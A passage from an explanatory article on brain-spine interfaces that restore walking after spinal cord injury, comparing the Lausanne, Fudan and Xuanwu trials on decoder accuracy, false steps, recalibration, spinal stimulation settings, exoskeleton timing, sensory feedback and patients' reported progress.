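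During free walking, there is no instruction to compare the decoder's output with, so the paper instead reports the decoder's peak probability at each step. The peak averaged 0.92 in the first session (13 steps) and 0.97 eleven months later (29 steps). These figures measure the decoder's confidence rather than its accuracy. Better evidence is that the man could start, stop and stand still at will, and that the decoder produced no false detections during a deliberate pause outdoors. He also climbed stairs, stepped over obstacles and went up and down a steep ramp twice as fast as without stimulation.

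He told reporters that he could walk 100 to 200 metres, depending on the day, and stand unsupported for two or three minutes. Physics World's *Brain–spine interface enables natural walking after spinal cord injury* also quotes his comparison with his earlier treatment: "now I am controlling the stimulation by my thoughts". His score on WISCI II, a standard 20-point scale of walking ability, rose from 6 to 16, but that gain covers both trials, including the years of stimulation before his brain implant.

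For home use, the team built the computer and radio equipment into a walker. The participant could put on the headset, check its position on a touchscreen and be ready in under five minutes without help. He used the system regularly for seven months. The review *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* says his calibration stayed stable over more than a year of home use, but the team's paper reports only seven months at home and nearly a year of stable decoding overall.

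Bacteria infected the tissue around the right brain implant, and surgeons removed the implant 167 days after the operation. The left one stayed in place and kept working. The man recovered with antibiotics, continued his training and received a replacement in March 2023.

Since then, the main advance has been to try such interfaces in people with more severe injuries, as Fudan and Xuanwu have done. In October 2026, Redacción Médica's *Una interfaz digital cerebro-médula devuelve el movimiento voluntario a 3 personas* reported a study in the journal *Med* in which a brain-spine interface restored voluntary movement to three people with motor-complete injuries, meaning they had no voluntary movement below the injury. The article contrasts these injuries with the incomplete one treated in Lausanne, and describes the study as a proof of concept, not the development of a therapy.

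### False steps and the cost of preventing them

A decoder can fail by missing a step or by triggering one that the person did not intend. Someone standing on crutches could fall in either case. A decoder that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 a minute, so even a 1% rate of false triggers would give a person trying to stand still six false steps a minute.

One remedy is to act only after three detections in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of three consecutive false detections is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and false steps fall to 0.0006 a minute, about one every 28 hours. The two extra decisions add at least 200 ms to the wait, and more when the decoder misses a real intention. If it detects a real intention 90% of the time, the average extra wait is about 260 ms.

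In practice, errors are not independent, partly because successive decisions share most of their data. When a 500 ms window moves forward by 100 ms, four-fifths of the signal stays the same. A Markov model also makes each decision depend on earlier ones. The causes of errors tend to last too, since a cough or a mouthful of food affects the recording for many decisions in a row.

Suppose that after one false trigger, the next decision has an 80% chance of also being false. The overall rate is still 1%, but the errors now come in runs that average five decisions, so there are 1.2 runs a minute. Of these runs, 64% last at least three decisions, so the three-in-a-row rule lets through about 0.77 false steps a minute. That is over a thousand times the rate calculated for independent errors.

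*Reclaiming Hand Functions after Complete Spinal Cord Injury with Epidural Brain-Computer Interface*, by Liu, Shan and colleagues, describes a trial at Xuanwu Hospital of NEO, a brain implant that Tsinghua University developed with Neuracle. NEO has eight electrodes on the dura. Its user, a man with a complete (grade A) spinal cord injury in the neck, closes a motorised glove by imagining a grasp. With two standard decoders, chewing caused false activations 100% of the time. A third decoder, which relies more on the pattern across electrodes, reduced this to 20%. Requiring a few more detections in a row would hardly have helped the standard decoders, because chewing lasts longer than those extra detections would take.

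Testing for rare errors also takes time. If a person stands still for ten minutes without a false step, the true rate of false steps could still be as high as 18 an hour, at 95% confidence. A convincing test for home use would need hours of standing, talking, eating and reaching for things.

The delay limits how a user can walk. A healthy adult takes about two steps a second, so a decoder with a delay of 1.1 seconds would be two steps behind. The Lausanne participant walked much more slowly, and the team assumed that his attempts to step were at least two seconds apart when counting them. At that pace a user can learn to think of each step in advance. But nobody can plan the step that corrects a stumble, and a decoder this slow could not supply it in time. Lim and colleagues measured an even longer lag, about 3.5 seconds, partly because their system used a window of nearly two seconds to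 make each decision. A lag that long may be tolerable for telling an exoskeleton to start or stop walking, but it is too long for choosing individual steps.

### What Fudan and Xuanwu have disclosed

Jia Fumin of Fudan's team told the university's newspaper, 复旦大学, that a patient might fall if the algorithm missed an attempt to lift the leg or decoded it a few seconds late. To get enough information from its electrodes' few channels, the team built a "lightweight" AI model, which it describes as fast, accurate and needing little computing power. Jia said the team needed nearly three years to achieve real-time decoding of movement intentions.

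According to 陈 and 栾, the implanted unit decodes the brain signals and then generates the commands for the spinal electrodes. The decoding has to need little computing power because an implant must run on very little energy and must not heat the surrounding tissue. The Lausanne decoder, by contrast, ran on an external computer. Using a single unit also removes a radio link, with its delays and dropouts.

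The word "lightweight" is too vague to identify the method. The Lausanne classifier, which is linear and has seven states, needs between 200,000 and 540,000 multiplications a second once it has its features, which is trivial for a modern chip. It would count as lightweight, and so would a small neural network. Neither the newspaper nor 陈 and 栾 report the type of model, the recordings used to train it, or how often it misses a step or triggers a false one.

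陈 and 栾 report that patients could move their legs under brain control within 24 hours of surgery, which suggests that the model, whatever it is, can start working with at most a day of recordings from a new user. That is plausible, given that the Lausanne decoder needed only minutes, but the report does not show how accurate those first movements were.

Even less is public about the decoder for Beinao-1, the implant in the Xuanwu trial. The news site Huanqiu says it uses a "self-developed" algorithm that is fast, accurate and suitable for several uses, including moving a cursor and a rehabilitation glove. People's Daily Online's *Brain to regain* (2026) reports that Xuanwu's first patient controls the spinal stimulator and the exoskeleton by imagining that he is lifting his legs. Neither source says whether the decoder distinguishes left from right or only detects a general wish to walk.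 Its 128 channels should give it more data than Fudan's decoder gets, but the number of channels alone does not determine accuracy. NEO works with eight channels, placed directly over the hand area.

| | Lausanne (legs) | NEO (hand) | Fudan (legs) | Beinao-1 at Xuanwu (legs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 64 channels in use, on the dura | 8 channels, on the dura | Two electrodes about 1 mm wide, channels undisclosed | 128 channels, on the dura |
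| Decoder | Linear classifier and Markov model | Classifier based on patterns across electrodes, and Markov model | "Lightweight" AI model | "Self-developed" algorithm |
| Training data from the user | 30 attempts per leg and 3 minutes of rest, for walking | Up to 10 minutes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Accuracy | 97% for hip movements, 74% for seven states | Average F1 score of 0.91 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
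| Delay | 1.1 seconds (seven states) | 1.2 seconds | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The F1 score for NEO combines the share of real grasps that the decoder detects with the share of its detections that are real. It is more informative than accuracy when the user is at rest most of the time. After the first calibration, NEO's accuracy was 94%, compared with 77% by chance, and its F1 score was 0.8, compared with 0.09 by chance. If the walking teams publish a single percentage, readers will also need the chance level to interpret it.

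Not all Chinese teams keep their methods secret. Liu and colleagues published NEO's frequency bands, its type of classifier and the classifier's failures. Fudan and the developers of Beinao-1 may have commercial reasons to wait to publish, since Fudan's system has its own start-up, Wiraxon, and Beinao-1's developers plan to apply for registration in 2027. They could still publish error rates and delays without revealing their algorithms. Jia told Fudan University in December 2025 that "we still know very little" about decoding movement from the brain.

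### Why signals change and how teams recalibrate

A decoder calibrated while its user is sitting may fail when the user stands up. Fudan's team found that lifting a leg produces different brain signals in the two positions. A difference is expected because a standing person has to shift weight to the other leg before lifting one, so the brain is preparing a different action. Standing also changes any surviving sensation from the legs and the activity of the trunk and neck muscles, whose signals can contaminate the recording. The brain may also shift very slightly inside the skull, which would change the distance between the cortex and an electrode on the dura.

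The safest solution is to calibrate the decoder in the position in which the patient will use it. One reason to be cautious about the results of Lim and colleagues is that their participant sat in bed while an experimenter wore the exoskeleton, so the study does not show how well the decoder would work for someone standing in the machine.

Signals also change from day to day with tiredness, attention and medication, and in the first weeks as the tissue heals around the electrodes. In the Lausanne study, the balance between frequencies shifted for about a month and then settled. After that, signal power fell by an average of 0.03 decibels a day, but decoding did not get worse during the study. The team regards this decline as stable, though a year at that rate would add up to 11 decibels, leaving less than a tenth of the original power.

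Some changes are improvements. The Lausanne participant's signals varied more strongly with his intentions as he practised. NEO's user showed the same trend over nine months, with a growing burst of fast activity whenever he imagined a grasp. Stronger signals can make a decoder worse, however, because a linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight. If a signal grows, so does the score, which may then cross the threshold at the wrong time.

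Recalibration deals with such changes by updating the weights. In Lausanne the participant followed instructions on a screen, and every 15 seconds the software combined the new recordings with a summary S of the old ones, giving less weight to older data. In simplified form:

S(new) = λ × S(old) + S(latest 15 seconds)

With λ at 0.9, for example, a recording from ten updates ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. When the team built a decoder from scratch, the computer at first helped produce the correct movement and then gradually withdrew its help, so that the participant didn't have to learn with a decoder that hardly worked.

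How often recalibration was necessary is not entirely clear. One decoder for six joints still worked after a two-month gap, but the paper's analysis of the walking decoders covers 44 versions over four months, or about one every three days. The team recalibrated whenever the participant or the physiotherapists thought it would help, so the frequency may reflect a wish for the best performance more than failures. The weights changed little between versions.

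Liu and colleagues took a different approach with NEO and chose features that drift less. Their decoder summarises each stretch of signal X, with one row per channel and frequency band, as a covariance matrix:

C = (1/N) × X × Xᵀ

N is the number of samples and Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged. Each entry of C shows how strongly two signals rise and fall together. The classifier compares these matrices using a Riemannian metric, a measure of distance that is fairly insensitive to overall changes in signal strength. Over several months it performed better than the two standard methods, and its F1 score rose while the man's signals grew stronger. Its sensitivity to spatial patterns also helped it reject chewing. The method has worked for one hand movement in one man, but walking would require it to separate at least two similar movements while the whole body is in motion.

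### Models pretrained on other people's recordings

All these decoders are trained on recordings from the person who uses them. An alternative is to pretrain a large model on recordings from many people and then adjust it to each patient, much as developers adapt a language model to a specialised task. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Foundation Model‑Driven Paradigms in Brain‑Computer Interface Encoding and Decoding*.

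For walking, a pretrained model might help mainly by making fewer mistakes in situations that the patient's own calibration did not cover, if it had learned from many people how standing, coughing and tiredness appear in brain signals. It might also extract more information from Fudan's few channels. Shortening calibration would matter less, because it already takes only five or ten minutes.

Wu and colleagues list small datasets and differences between recordings among the field's main problems, and both are acute in the Chinese trials. Fudan has only four patients, and some people received Beinao-1 after a stroke or to restore speech. The two implants record such different signals that a model trained on one could not be used with the other without changes. Even with identical hardware, the same electrode lies over a slightly different part of the brain in each person. In *Invasive neurophysiology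 and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding in patients*, Merk, Köhler and colleagues (2026) combine recordings from implants with maps of the brain's connections, which may offer a common frame of reference for different patients. They aim to improve treatments that adjust brain stimulation automatically, and it is uncertain whether the method would help with leg movements after a spinal injury.

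EEG data are much more plentiful, but they lack some of the information a walking decoder needs. In NEO's user, scalp recordings showed no significant response to imagined movement above 40 Hz, whereas the implant picked up activity beyond 200 Hz. His F1 score was 0.16 with EEG and 0.90 with the implant. Toni, De Seta and colleagues (2026) studied the legs directly in *Decoding lower-limb movement attempts from electro-encephalographic signals in spinal cord injury patients*. They could often tell an attempted movement from rest, but telling left from right was much harder, and hip from knee harder still. Combining several time windows made left and right easier to separate, and in one patient the team could distinguish left, right and rest better than chance. Pretraining may improve these results, but it cannot recover differences between the legs that are missing from the scalp signal.

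There is also little clinical evidence for using pretrained models to restore walking. *基于脑电信号的脑机接口智能解码技术及临床应用* (郑, 杜 and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI methods for EEG, including general-purpose models, and finds that clinical maturity varies widely between applications. It covers stroke recovery, language and vision, epilepsy, disorders of consciousness and psychiatric diagnosis, but has no separate category for walking after spinal cord injury. Fudan has not disclosed what data its model learned from, so it may already use some form of pretraining. The decoders in Lausanne and at Xuanwu, whose methods are public, use simple classifiers and a few minutes of the user's own data. A pretrained model would have to make fewer errors than these decoders when the user is standing.

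## Turning a decoded intention into a step

A decoder produces only a label and a number, such as "left hip" and 90%. Before that can move a leg, someone has to decide which contacts on the spinal paddle carry current, how strong the pulses are, how many the stimulator delivers each second and when they stop. These settings change when the foot leaves the ground and again when it lands. If the patient also wears an exoskeleton, its motors have to start at the right moment too.

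### How stimulation selects a muscle

The pulses excite sensory fibres in a dorsal root, and these fibres activate motor neurons in the segment of the spinal cord that the root enters, as the review *Neuroprosthetics* explains. Many of the fibres come from stretch receptors in muscles and mainly excite the motor neurons of the same muscle. A surgeon can therefore target a group of muscles by choosing which root to stimulate.

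The stimulation has to be aimed precisely. Rowald, Komi and colleagues (2022), in *Activity-dependent spinal cord neuromodulation rapidly restores trunk and leg motor functions*, simulated electrodes at different distances from the midline of the cord. A contact 2.3 mm from the midline separated left from right best, but shifting it sideways by 1 mm halved its selectivity. Surgeons cannot avoid errors of that size, so the team designed a new paddle with its outer contacts 4.7 mm from the midline, where small shifts matter less. During the operations, moving the paddle about 2 mm up or down the spine also made it less selective.

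Raising the amplitude recruits more fibres in the target root, but in the simulations it also recruited other roots, especially on the opposite side. If a pulse meant for the left hip is too strong, it may therefore also move the right leg. Contacts along the midline can reduce this by steering the current back towards the target.

The duration of each pulse matters too, because the charge it delivers is the current multiplied by the duration:

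Q = I × w

Two common pulse durations for stimulation are 210 and 450 microseconds. At a current of 5 milliamps, the shorter pulse delivers 1.05 microcoulombs of charge and the longer one delivers 2.25. According to *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery*, a longer pulse works at a lower current but is less selective because it recruits a wider range of fibres.

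Stimulation frequency influences whether the leg bends or straightens. Rowald and colleagues used 100 pulses a second for muscles that bend the leg and 20 for muscles that straighten it. The pattern is similar with steady stimulation. The review *Spinal Cord Stimulation for Functional Restoration in Spinal Cord Injury* lists a 2007 study of 15 people with grade A injuries in which 5 to 15 pulses a second made the legs straighten, while 25 to 50 made them bend and straighten alternately as the participants lay on their backs. No single frequency is best for walking because the effect also depends on which contacts are active and what the person is doing.

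*Stimulation parameters* describes a model, based on human, monkey and computer data, in which the range of settings that can turn a weak surviving command into movement narrows as the injury becomes more severe. If many fibres survive, a brain-spine interface may largely amplify the patient's own command at the right moment. If almost none survive, the pulses have to produce the movement by themselves, and the decoder's timing matters even more.

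### From single movements to alternating steps

To produce a walking pattern, Rowald and colleagues first built a library of settings for individual movements. They delivered half-second bursts while the participant lay down, watched which muscles responded and adjusted the contacts. This took no more than an hour. They then arranged the settings in the order in which motor neurons become active when a healthy person walks.

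| Movement | Main muscles | Pulses per second | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending the hip | Iliopsoas and rectus femoris, at the front of the hip and thigh | 100 | Swing |
| Bending the whole leg | The same two, plus semitendinosus (behind the thigh) and tibialis anterior (front of the shin) | 100 | Swing |
| Accepting weight | Rectus femoris and vastus lateralis, which straighten the knee | 20 | Stance |
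| Pushing off | Semitendinosus and the calf muscles | 20 | Stance |

The same sequence runs on both sides, half a cycle apart. While the left leg receives rapid pulses that bend it, the right leg receives slower pulses that keep it straight enough to bear weight. A clicker, a motion sensor or a brain decoder can trigger each part, or the whole sequence can repeat on a fixed schedule.

With such sequences, three people with complete paralysis took steps on a treadmill on their first day of stimulation, but their legs straightened poorly and a harness had to carry much of their weight. This is a good reason to add an exoskeleton, which can hold a knee straight when the muscles cannot.

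The choice of paddle also affects which muscles stimulation can reach. Rowald and colleagues compared their design with the Specify 5-6-5, a paddle surgeons originally used to treat pain. The Specify was 18.8 mm shorter and could not reach all the relevant roots in their three participants. Xuanwu's trial uses a paddle with the same 5-6-5 layout. If it is also the same length, it may not reach the roots for some of the muscles needed for a full step, though the exoskeleton's motors could make up for weakness at the hip or knee.

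Timed bursts aimed at a few roots also preserve more of the sensory information from the limbs than continuous stimulation does. An electrical pulse in a sensory fibre sends signals in both directions, and those travelling down towards the leg can collide with natural signals on their way up and cancel them. Xie and colleagues warn that continuous stimulation over a wide area can therefore disrupt the feedback that walking requires. However, *Stimulation parameters* points out that continuous stimulation produced some of the field's best-known results in people with motor-complete injuries, including standing with full weight on the legs. This may be because standing relies less than walking on constant updates from the limbs.

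### Fudan's model of the nerve roots

Each contact on a 16-contact paddle can be positive, negative or off, which gives 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, arrangements, not counting the choices of amplitude, frequency and pulse width. Testing each arrangement for ten seconds would take more than 13 years. Fudan's team uses a computer model of the patient to rule out most of them before testing.

The model begins with three types of MRI scan, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *MRI-Based Modeling of the Lumbosacral Spine for Epidural Electrical Stimulation*. One shows the outline of the spinal cord, and another locates the ganglia, the clusters of sensory nerve cells on the dorsal roots. The third shows the roots and takes 29 of the 35 minutes of scanning. With preparation, a session lasts about an hour, according to *An open-access lumbosacral spine MRI dataset*, the team's account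 of the scans it has released.

People then trace each root by hand, from the first lumbar segment to the second sacral one. This is difficult because the roots crowd together near the bottom of the cord and look much like nearby ligaments. Software turns the tracings into a three-dimensional model that includes the dura and the fluid around the cord. The public dataset comes from 14 healthy volunteers, 12 of them men, with an average age of 23.

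Two people traced every root independently, and they disagreed most about the first and second sacral roots, which serve the calf muscles among others. Fudan's Liu and colleagues note that even these differences were smaller than the 10 mm width of a 5-6-5 paddle. That standard is lenient, because if a shift of 1 or 2 mm can make a contact noticeably less selective, a root misplaced by several millimetres in the model could lead the software to recommend the wrong contact.

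The team also scanned a 33-year-old man who had been paraplegic for 21 months with a grade B injury at T8. His spinal cord below the injury looked much like the volunteers'. One patient is not enough to show that this is generally true, and the team says it needs more scans and statistical tests.

The next stage calculates how current spreads from the paddle. Finite-element software divides the model into many small blocks and gives each a conductivity σ, since fluid conducts much better than nerve tissue. In a standard calculation of this kind, the software finds the voltage V at which as much current leaves each block as enters it:

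∇ · (σ∇V) = 0

The electric field is the slope of that voltage, and a strong field along a root makes its fibres more likely to fire. The article shows four settings, one for flexing each hip and one for extending each knee. For left hip flexion, the simulation searches for contacts that produce a strong field at the left L1 root and weak fields elsewhere.

Fudan's newspaper, 复旦大学, describes a simulation that extends beyond nerve activity to the muscles and bones. The software estimates which nerves a setting would activate and how the simulated body would move in response. The team adjusts the settings on the computer and rules out most of the ineffective ones before trying any on the patient.

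Rowald and colleagues provide some support for this approach. In their three participants, models built from each person's own scans predicted the best paddle position more accurately than a generic model. But the team also used functional MRI, which detects activity, to find where the sensory fibres from particular muscles enter the cord. The published Fudan model relies on anatomy alone, and Liu and colleagues do not compare its simulated fields with a patient's muscle responses. A scan also cannot show how excitable the circuits below an injury have become, or how much force a wasted muscle can produce.

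Measurements during training can fill some of these gaps. Infrared cameras track the patient's gait, and each day the team uses the recordings, brain signals and muscle activity to refine the simulation. For example, if the model predicts a high step and the foot barely leaves the floor, the team can correct the estimated muscle response or choose another setting. The newspaper says patients walk better as the model improves and they get used to it. Since both happen at once, better walking alone does not show that the model has become more accurate.

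In the longer term, the team aims to adjust stimulation while the leg is moving. In October 2024, before the first operation, the same newspaper reported that the researchers had also tested motion sensors and pressure-sensitive insoles, and had built datasets of healthy and abnormal walking. They wanted the implant to decode an intention and issue a stimulation command in roughly 100 milliseconds, about half a healthy person's reaction time. That would be much faster than the 1.1 seconds measured in Lausanne, although the figures are not directly comparable.

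### Xuanwu's control sequence

*Integrated spinal cord electrical stimulation system, spinal cord electrical stimulation method* (Duan, Shan and colleagues, 2026), patent CN 120789483 B, describes Xuanwu Hospital's plan for coordinating a stimulator with an exoskeleton. Duan, Shan and colleagues filed the application in July 2025, two months after the hospital's first operation. The patented design is not necessarily the one that a patient used.

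In this design, a main control unit receives the brain signals, filters them twice, removes artefacts and extracts the type of movement the person intends and its strength. It then checks what the exoskeleton is doing. Sensors on the frame may measure the force, angle and speed of the joints, the pressure under the feet and the posture of the trunk.

The unit looks up the combination of intended movement and exoskeleton state in a library of preset parameters. The state matters because the same intention can call for different actions. If the person tries to lift the left leg while it is carrying most of their weight, for instance, an immediate step could cause a fall. Each entry in the library specifies:

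- the segment of the spinal cord to stimulate
- the stimulation settings
- the action the motors should perform
- a "stimulation start advance", A
- a delay between stimulation and movement of the motors, D

The control unit calculates a compensation c from the strength of the intention and subtracts it from the advance. If it makes its decision at time t, the two starting times are

t(stimulation) = t + (A − c)

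t(motor) = t(stimulation) + D

The patent's claims give no values, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the advance is 120 ms, the compensation 20 ms and the delay 80 ms. Stimulation starts 120 − 20 = 100 ms after the decision, and the motor starts 80 ms later, at 180 ms.

The word "advance" is confusing here because a larger advance makes stimulation start later. It probably refers to stimulation starting before the motor. Muscles take time to build force after the first pulse, so stimulating them before the motor starts lets them contribute when the frame begins to move.

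Under the claims, the strength of the intention affects only the timing of the step. If the compensation in the example rose to 50 ms, stimulation would start at 70 ms and the motor at 150 ms, but the current and the movement would still come from the same library entry. The claims don't specify whether the compensation grows or shrinks with effort. If it grows, stronger effort would bring the step forward without making it higher. In the Lausanne system, by contrast, the decoder's output adjusted the strength of stimulation.

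### When one signal is late

To see why coordination matters, suppose that stimulation bends the leg for 300 ms and the motor's swing movement also lasts 300 ms. The table continues the invented example and delays one signal at a time by 150 ms.

| Situation | Stimulation | Motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 100–400 ms | 180–480 ms | They work together for 220 ms |
| Stimulation 150 ms late | 250–550 ms | 180–480 ms | Muscles are still bending the leg 70 ms after the swing should have ended |
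| Motor 150 ms late | 100–400 ms | 330–630 ms | Muscles pull against a stationary frame for 230 ms, then help the motor for only 70 ms |

Late stimulation is probably more dangerous than a late motor. The exoskeleton starts to move a passive leg, and the muscles may then contract to bend the knee just as the foot lands and the leg has to bear weight. A stiff exoskeleton might prevent a collapse, but its motors would work against the patient's muscles. When the motor is late, most of the muscles' effort is wasted, and the exoskeleton's sensors could register the force as a spasm or an obstacle.

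If the decision itself is late, stimulation and motor stay coordinated with each other, but the whole step comes later than the person expects, and they may already have shifted their weight.

The system in the patent calculates the motor's starting time from the planned start of stimulation. The patent's claims include no step in which the stimulator confirms that it has begun, so a lost radio message would not stop the motor. The optional sensors for muscle activity could detect a missing contraction, but the claims don't connect them to any decision to wait or stop. A real system could include such a check. Waiting for confirmation would make every step slightly slower, but that seems reasonable for someone who could fall.

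### Connecting devices from different companies

Timing is harder to control when the brain implant, spinal stimulator and exoskeleton come from three companies. Each device may have its own clock, radio link and software, and may not be designed to accept outside commands. If a stimulator always responds 40 ms late, engineers can send its command 40 ms early, but no single correction will work if the delay varies unpredictably between 10 and 90 ms. A software update from one company could also upset settings that the hospital tested with the other companies' devices.

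Regulation adds to the difficulty, because changing an approved device may invalidate the safety tests behind its approval. In an American study, Lim and colleagues used an awkward workaround to control a commercial exoskeleton, the Ekso GT, without modifying it. They attached a small motorised lever to its controller, and the lever pressed the "step" button whenever the decoder detected an intention to walk. A microphone picked up the tone that the exoskeleton makes at the end of each step, which signalled that the system could request another.

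This arrangement kept the exoskeleton's approved safety features and let an experimenter disconnect the brain interface quickly. But each step lasted about 2.5 seconds, the exoskeleton could not pause halfway, and the decoder updated its decision only when a step ended. A user who changed their mind just after the foot left the ground would have had to complete the step.

Rowald and colleagues faced a similar problem with an existing implanted pulse generator, and added wireless modules so that a computer could change its settings in real time. The main control unit in Xuanwu's patent is meant to coordinate all three devices, but each manufacturer would still have to provide a reliable connection to it. Fudan's planned single implant would avoid some of these connections and make one company responsible for more of the timing, which should make faults easier to trace.

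### Returning sensation through the brain

Many users cannot feel where their foot is, even when a step is well timed. Lim and colleagues, from the University of Southern California, the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Irvine, tried to supply this information by stimulating the sensory cortex, the part of the brain that processes touch and body position.

Their only participant, the 50-year-old woman with epilepsy, had the electrode grids for 19 days, and the experiments began on day 11. An experimenter wore the exoskeleton, and whenever one of its legs swung forward, the system stimulated the opposite side of the participant's brain. One pair of electrodes produced tingling from the back of her right lower leg to the heel, and another produced it in the back of her left lower leg.

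In one test, an experimenter took two to eight steps out of the woman's sight and hearing, and she counted the steps from the tingling alone. She counted correctly in all 14 trials for the right leg and 86% of the 14 for the left, or about 93% overall. In another test, the team delivered 25 stimuli to each leg and 25 blank ones that should have produced no sensation, in random order. She correctly identified 96% of the stimuli to the right leg, 84% of those to the left and all the blank ones.

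She then used the complete system for ten runs over two days, about 25 minutes in total. The correlation between the instructions to walk or rest and the decoder's output was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. USC's press release, Abrams (2026), in *Researchers test a two-way brain interface with wearable robotic legs*, describes this as detecting the intention to walk about 92% of the time, but a correlation is not a percentage of correct answers. If the two signals spend equal time in each state and errors are equally common in both directions, they agree for a share of the time equal to

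(1 + r) / 2

A correlation of 0.92 would then mean 96% agreement. But the calculation leaves out the system's lag of about 3.5 seconds, which would matter much more to a user than the difference between 92% and 96%. The lag was 2.2 seconds before the researchers connected the exoskeleton and the sensory stimulation.

The team also tested the exoskeleton without sensory stimulation (correlation 0.93) and stimulation without the exoskeleton (0.94). These controls are good evidence that the decoder was not just detecting electrical interference from the stimulation. They also show that artificial sensation did not measurably improve her control, which is unsurprising because she could watch the exoskeleton on camera and was not trying to keep her own balance. She could interpret the signals, but the study could not test whether they would prevent falls.

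The researchers have permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to try the system in people with paraplegia. Abrams reports that they plan to implant the electrodes for 30 days at a time.

### Returning sensation through the spinal cord

The Brown University experiment used a second spinal electrode array instead of a brain implant. In *Perilesional Neuromodulation Replaces Lost Sensorimotor Function in Persons with Spinal Cord Injury*, Calvert, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe treating three people with long-standing motor-complete injuries. The lower array activated the leg muscles, and the upper one lay where sensory pathways to the brain still worked. The two-week study took place entirely in hospital.

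Brown University's *Study: Electrical stimulation can restore ability to move limbs* describes how participants used knobs and sliders to adjust the location, speed and intensity of stimulation until their legs reached a target position. A machine-learning model then used these results to predict which settings would produce the muscle activity the team wanted. Fudan's simulation also addresses the problem of too many possible settings, but it starts from anatomy, whereas Brown's model learned from how each participant's muscles responded. The two methods could work together, with a simulation narrowing the choices before a patient tests any.

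For sensory feedback, the participants chose a place on the body where they could feel the upper array, such as the chest, arm or back. The team linked the intensity of the sensation to the angle of the knee, so a change in the sensation in the chest, for example, indicated that the knee was bending. The participants did not regain normal feeling in their legs.

Physiotherapists then placed the blindfolded participants' legs in different positions, and the participants used their arms to show how far they thought each knee was bent. The university reports "high accuracy" but gives no average error in degrees, so it is hard to judge how useful the signal would be on a staircase.

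In the final experiment, both arrays worked at once while the participants stepped on a treadmill, supported by a ceiling harness and assisted by physiotherapists. The participants could activate muscles appropriate for walking and report when their feet struck the treadmill. None reported harm from the electrodes or the stimulation, although two weeks is too short to reveal long-term problems.

Lim and colleagues prefer to stimulate the brain, partly because feeling a leg movement in the chest or arm could be confusing and partly because a second spinal array may require more surgery. The Brown results suggest that people can learn to use such a substitute sensation within days. The sensation also conveyed how far the knee was bent, whereas the tingling in the American exoskeleton study indicated only that a leg was swinging. But a person who feels something in the leg itself should have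 less to learn.

Neither team compared falls or walking speed with and without feedback in people who were bearing their own weight. The claims in Xuanwu's patent include sensors that send information about the legs to the controller, but no stimulation that would pass it on to the patient.

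## What the implanted patients could do before and after

Fudan and Xuanwu have publicly described five men with paralysed legs who received a brain implant and a spinal stimulator to restore walking. Fudan's team operated on four of them in Shanghai between 8 January and 3 March 2025, and Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing treated the fifth that May. The names in the table come from press reports, and at least two are pseudonyms.

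| Patient | Injury | Implant date | Training | Aids | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, 34 | Fall from a height; legs paralysed for two years | 8 January 2025 | Nearly 7 hours a day | Harness with a standing frame, later with a walker | More than 5 m on day 14; longer and higher steps by day 49 |
| Zhao | Work accident; badly wasted leg muscles | 5 February 2025 | 5 to 7 hours a day | Harness | Lifted and straightened his legs while seated on day 3; later stood and stepped |
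| Wen | Work accident; screws from a fracture repair | 25 February 2025 | 5 to 7 hours a day | Harness and parallel bars | Stepped over obstacles by day 7 |
| Zhou, a seafarer | Accident in Serbia | 3 March 2025 | 5 to 7 hours a day | Unspecified | Moved his legs the next day; stepped with aids within a year |
| "Zhiping" | Road accident; complete injury, at least about four years old | May 2025 | An hour a day, five days a week, in the trial's plan | Exoskeleton, later braces and crutches | Moved both thighs himself and walked with braces after five months |

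Fudan's own accounts do not give the level or AIS grade of the four men's injuries, so the injury column is short. 海峡都市报 calls Lin's paraplegia complete, but newspapers often use that word for anyone who cannot move their legs, which would include people at grade B. China Daily's *Novel surgery helps paralyzed patients get back on their feet* (2025) adds that all four were in their 30s and had accidents at work. None of these accounts includes strength, balance or walking scores from before the surgery, so the only baseline is the general statement that the men could not use their legs.

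### Lin's first seven weeks

Lin is from Guangdong province in southern China. According to Fudan University, his fall also caused bleeding in the brain and left his legs "completely non-functional". He sought treatment in Kunming, Guangzhou and Beijing without success. On 5 October 2024, the day he read the university's call for volunteers, he applied to join the study. He had the operation three months later. The bleeding could have damaged the brain areas the decoder reads, but the electrodes evidently picked up a usable signal.

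On the first day after surgery, Lin's right leg bent slowly while he lay in bed. On day 3, he could move both legs under brain control. The university's newspaper, 复旦大学, also reports that each of the first three patients could raise either leg on day 1, which does not match its own timeline for Lin.

On day 10, Lin took steps with both legs while an overhead harness carried part of his weight. Jia Fumin later told Fudan University that the team had expected brain-controlled stepping to take three weeks, and that everyone had thought even that was too ambitious. By day 14, Lin could quickly lift his right leg over a moving obstacle and, still in the harness, walk just over five metres with a standing frame.

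The reports leave out how much of Lin's weight the harness carried, which makes it hard to judge how much of an achievement his five-metre walk was. A 70 kg man's legs would have to support 35 kg if the harness took half his weight, but only 7 kg if it took 90%. A harness also prevents falls, so a late or missed command would have done little harm. The walk is good evidence that the decoder, the stimulator and Lin's muscles could produce several steps in a row, but weak evidence about his strength or balance.

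The obstacle task reveals more about the patient's control. A stimulator running on a fixed schedule could make the legs alternate regardless of what the person intended, but would be unlikely to raise the right leg just as an obstacle arrived. The task also requires a fairly short delay between the brain's command and the leg's movement. Jia told China Daily that this delay is hundreds of milliseconds. In 海峡都市报, he said the team had reached roughly 100 milliseconds in tests outside the body and the delay in a person would be longer. Neither report gives a delay measured in a walking patient.

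By day 49, Lin could use a walker in the harness without another person's help. He needed weaker stimulation to lift his legs than when he left hospital, and his steps were longer and higher. He may have needed less stimulation because more of the command was coming from him, because his muscles had grown stronger, or because the team had found better settings.

Lin practised for nearly seven hours a day. The Beijing trial's plan is an hour a day, five days a week, or 260 hours in a year, which a patient at Lin's pace would pass in 38 days of training. Comparing the two hospitals' patients by weeks since surgery is therefore misleading. 海峡都市报 reports that each of Lin's training days meant 14 hours of work for the research team, so a hospital would struggle to offer his schedule to many people.

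### Changes in feeling, sweating and muscle control

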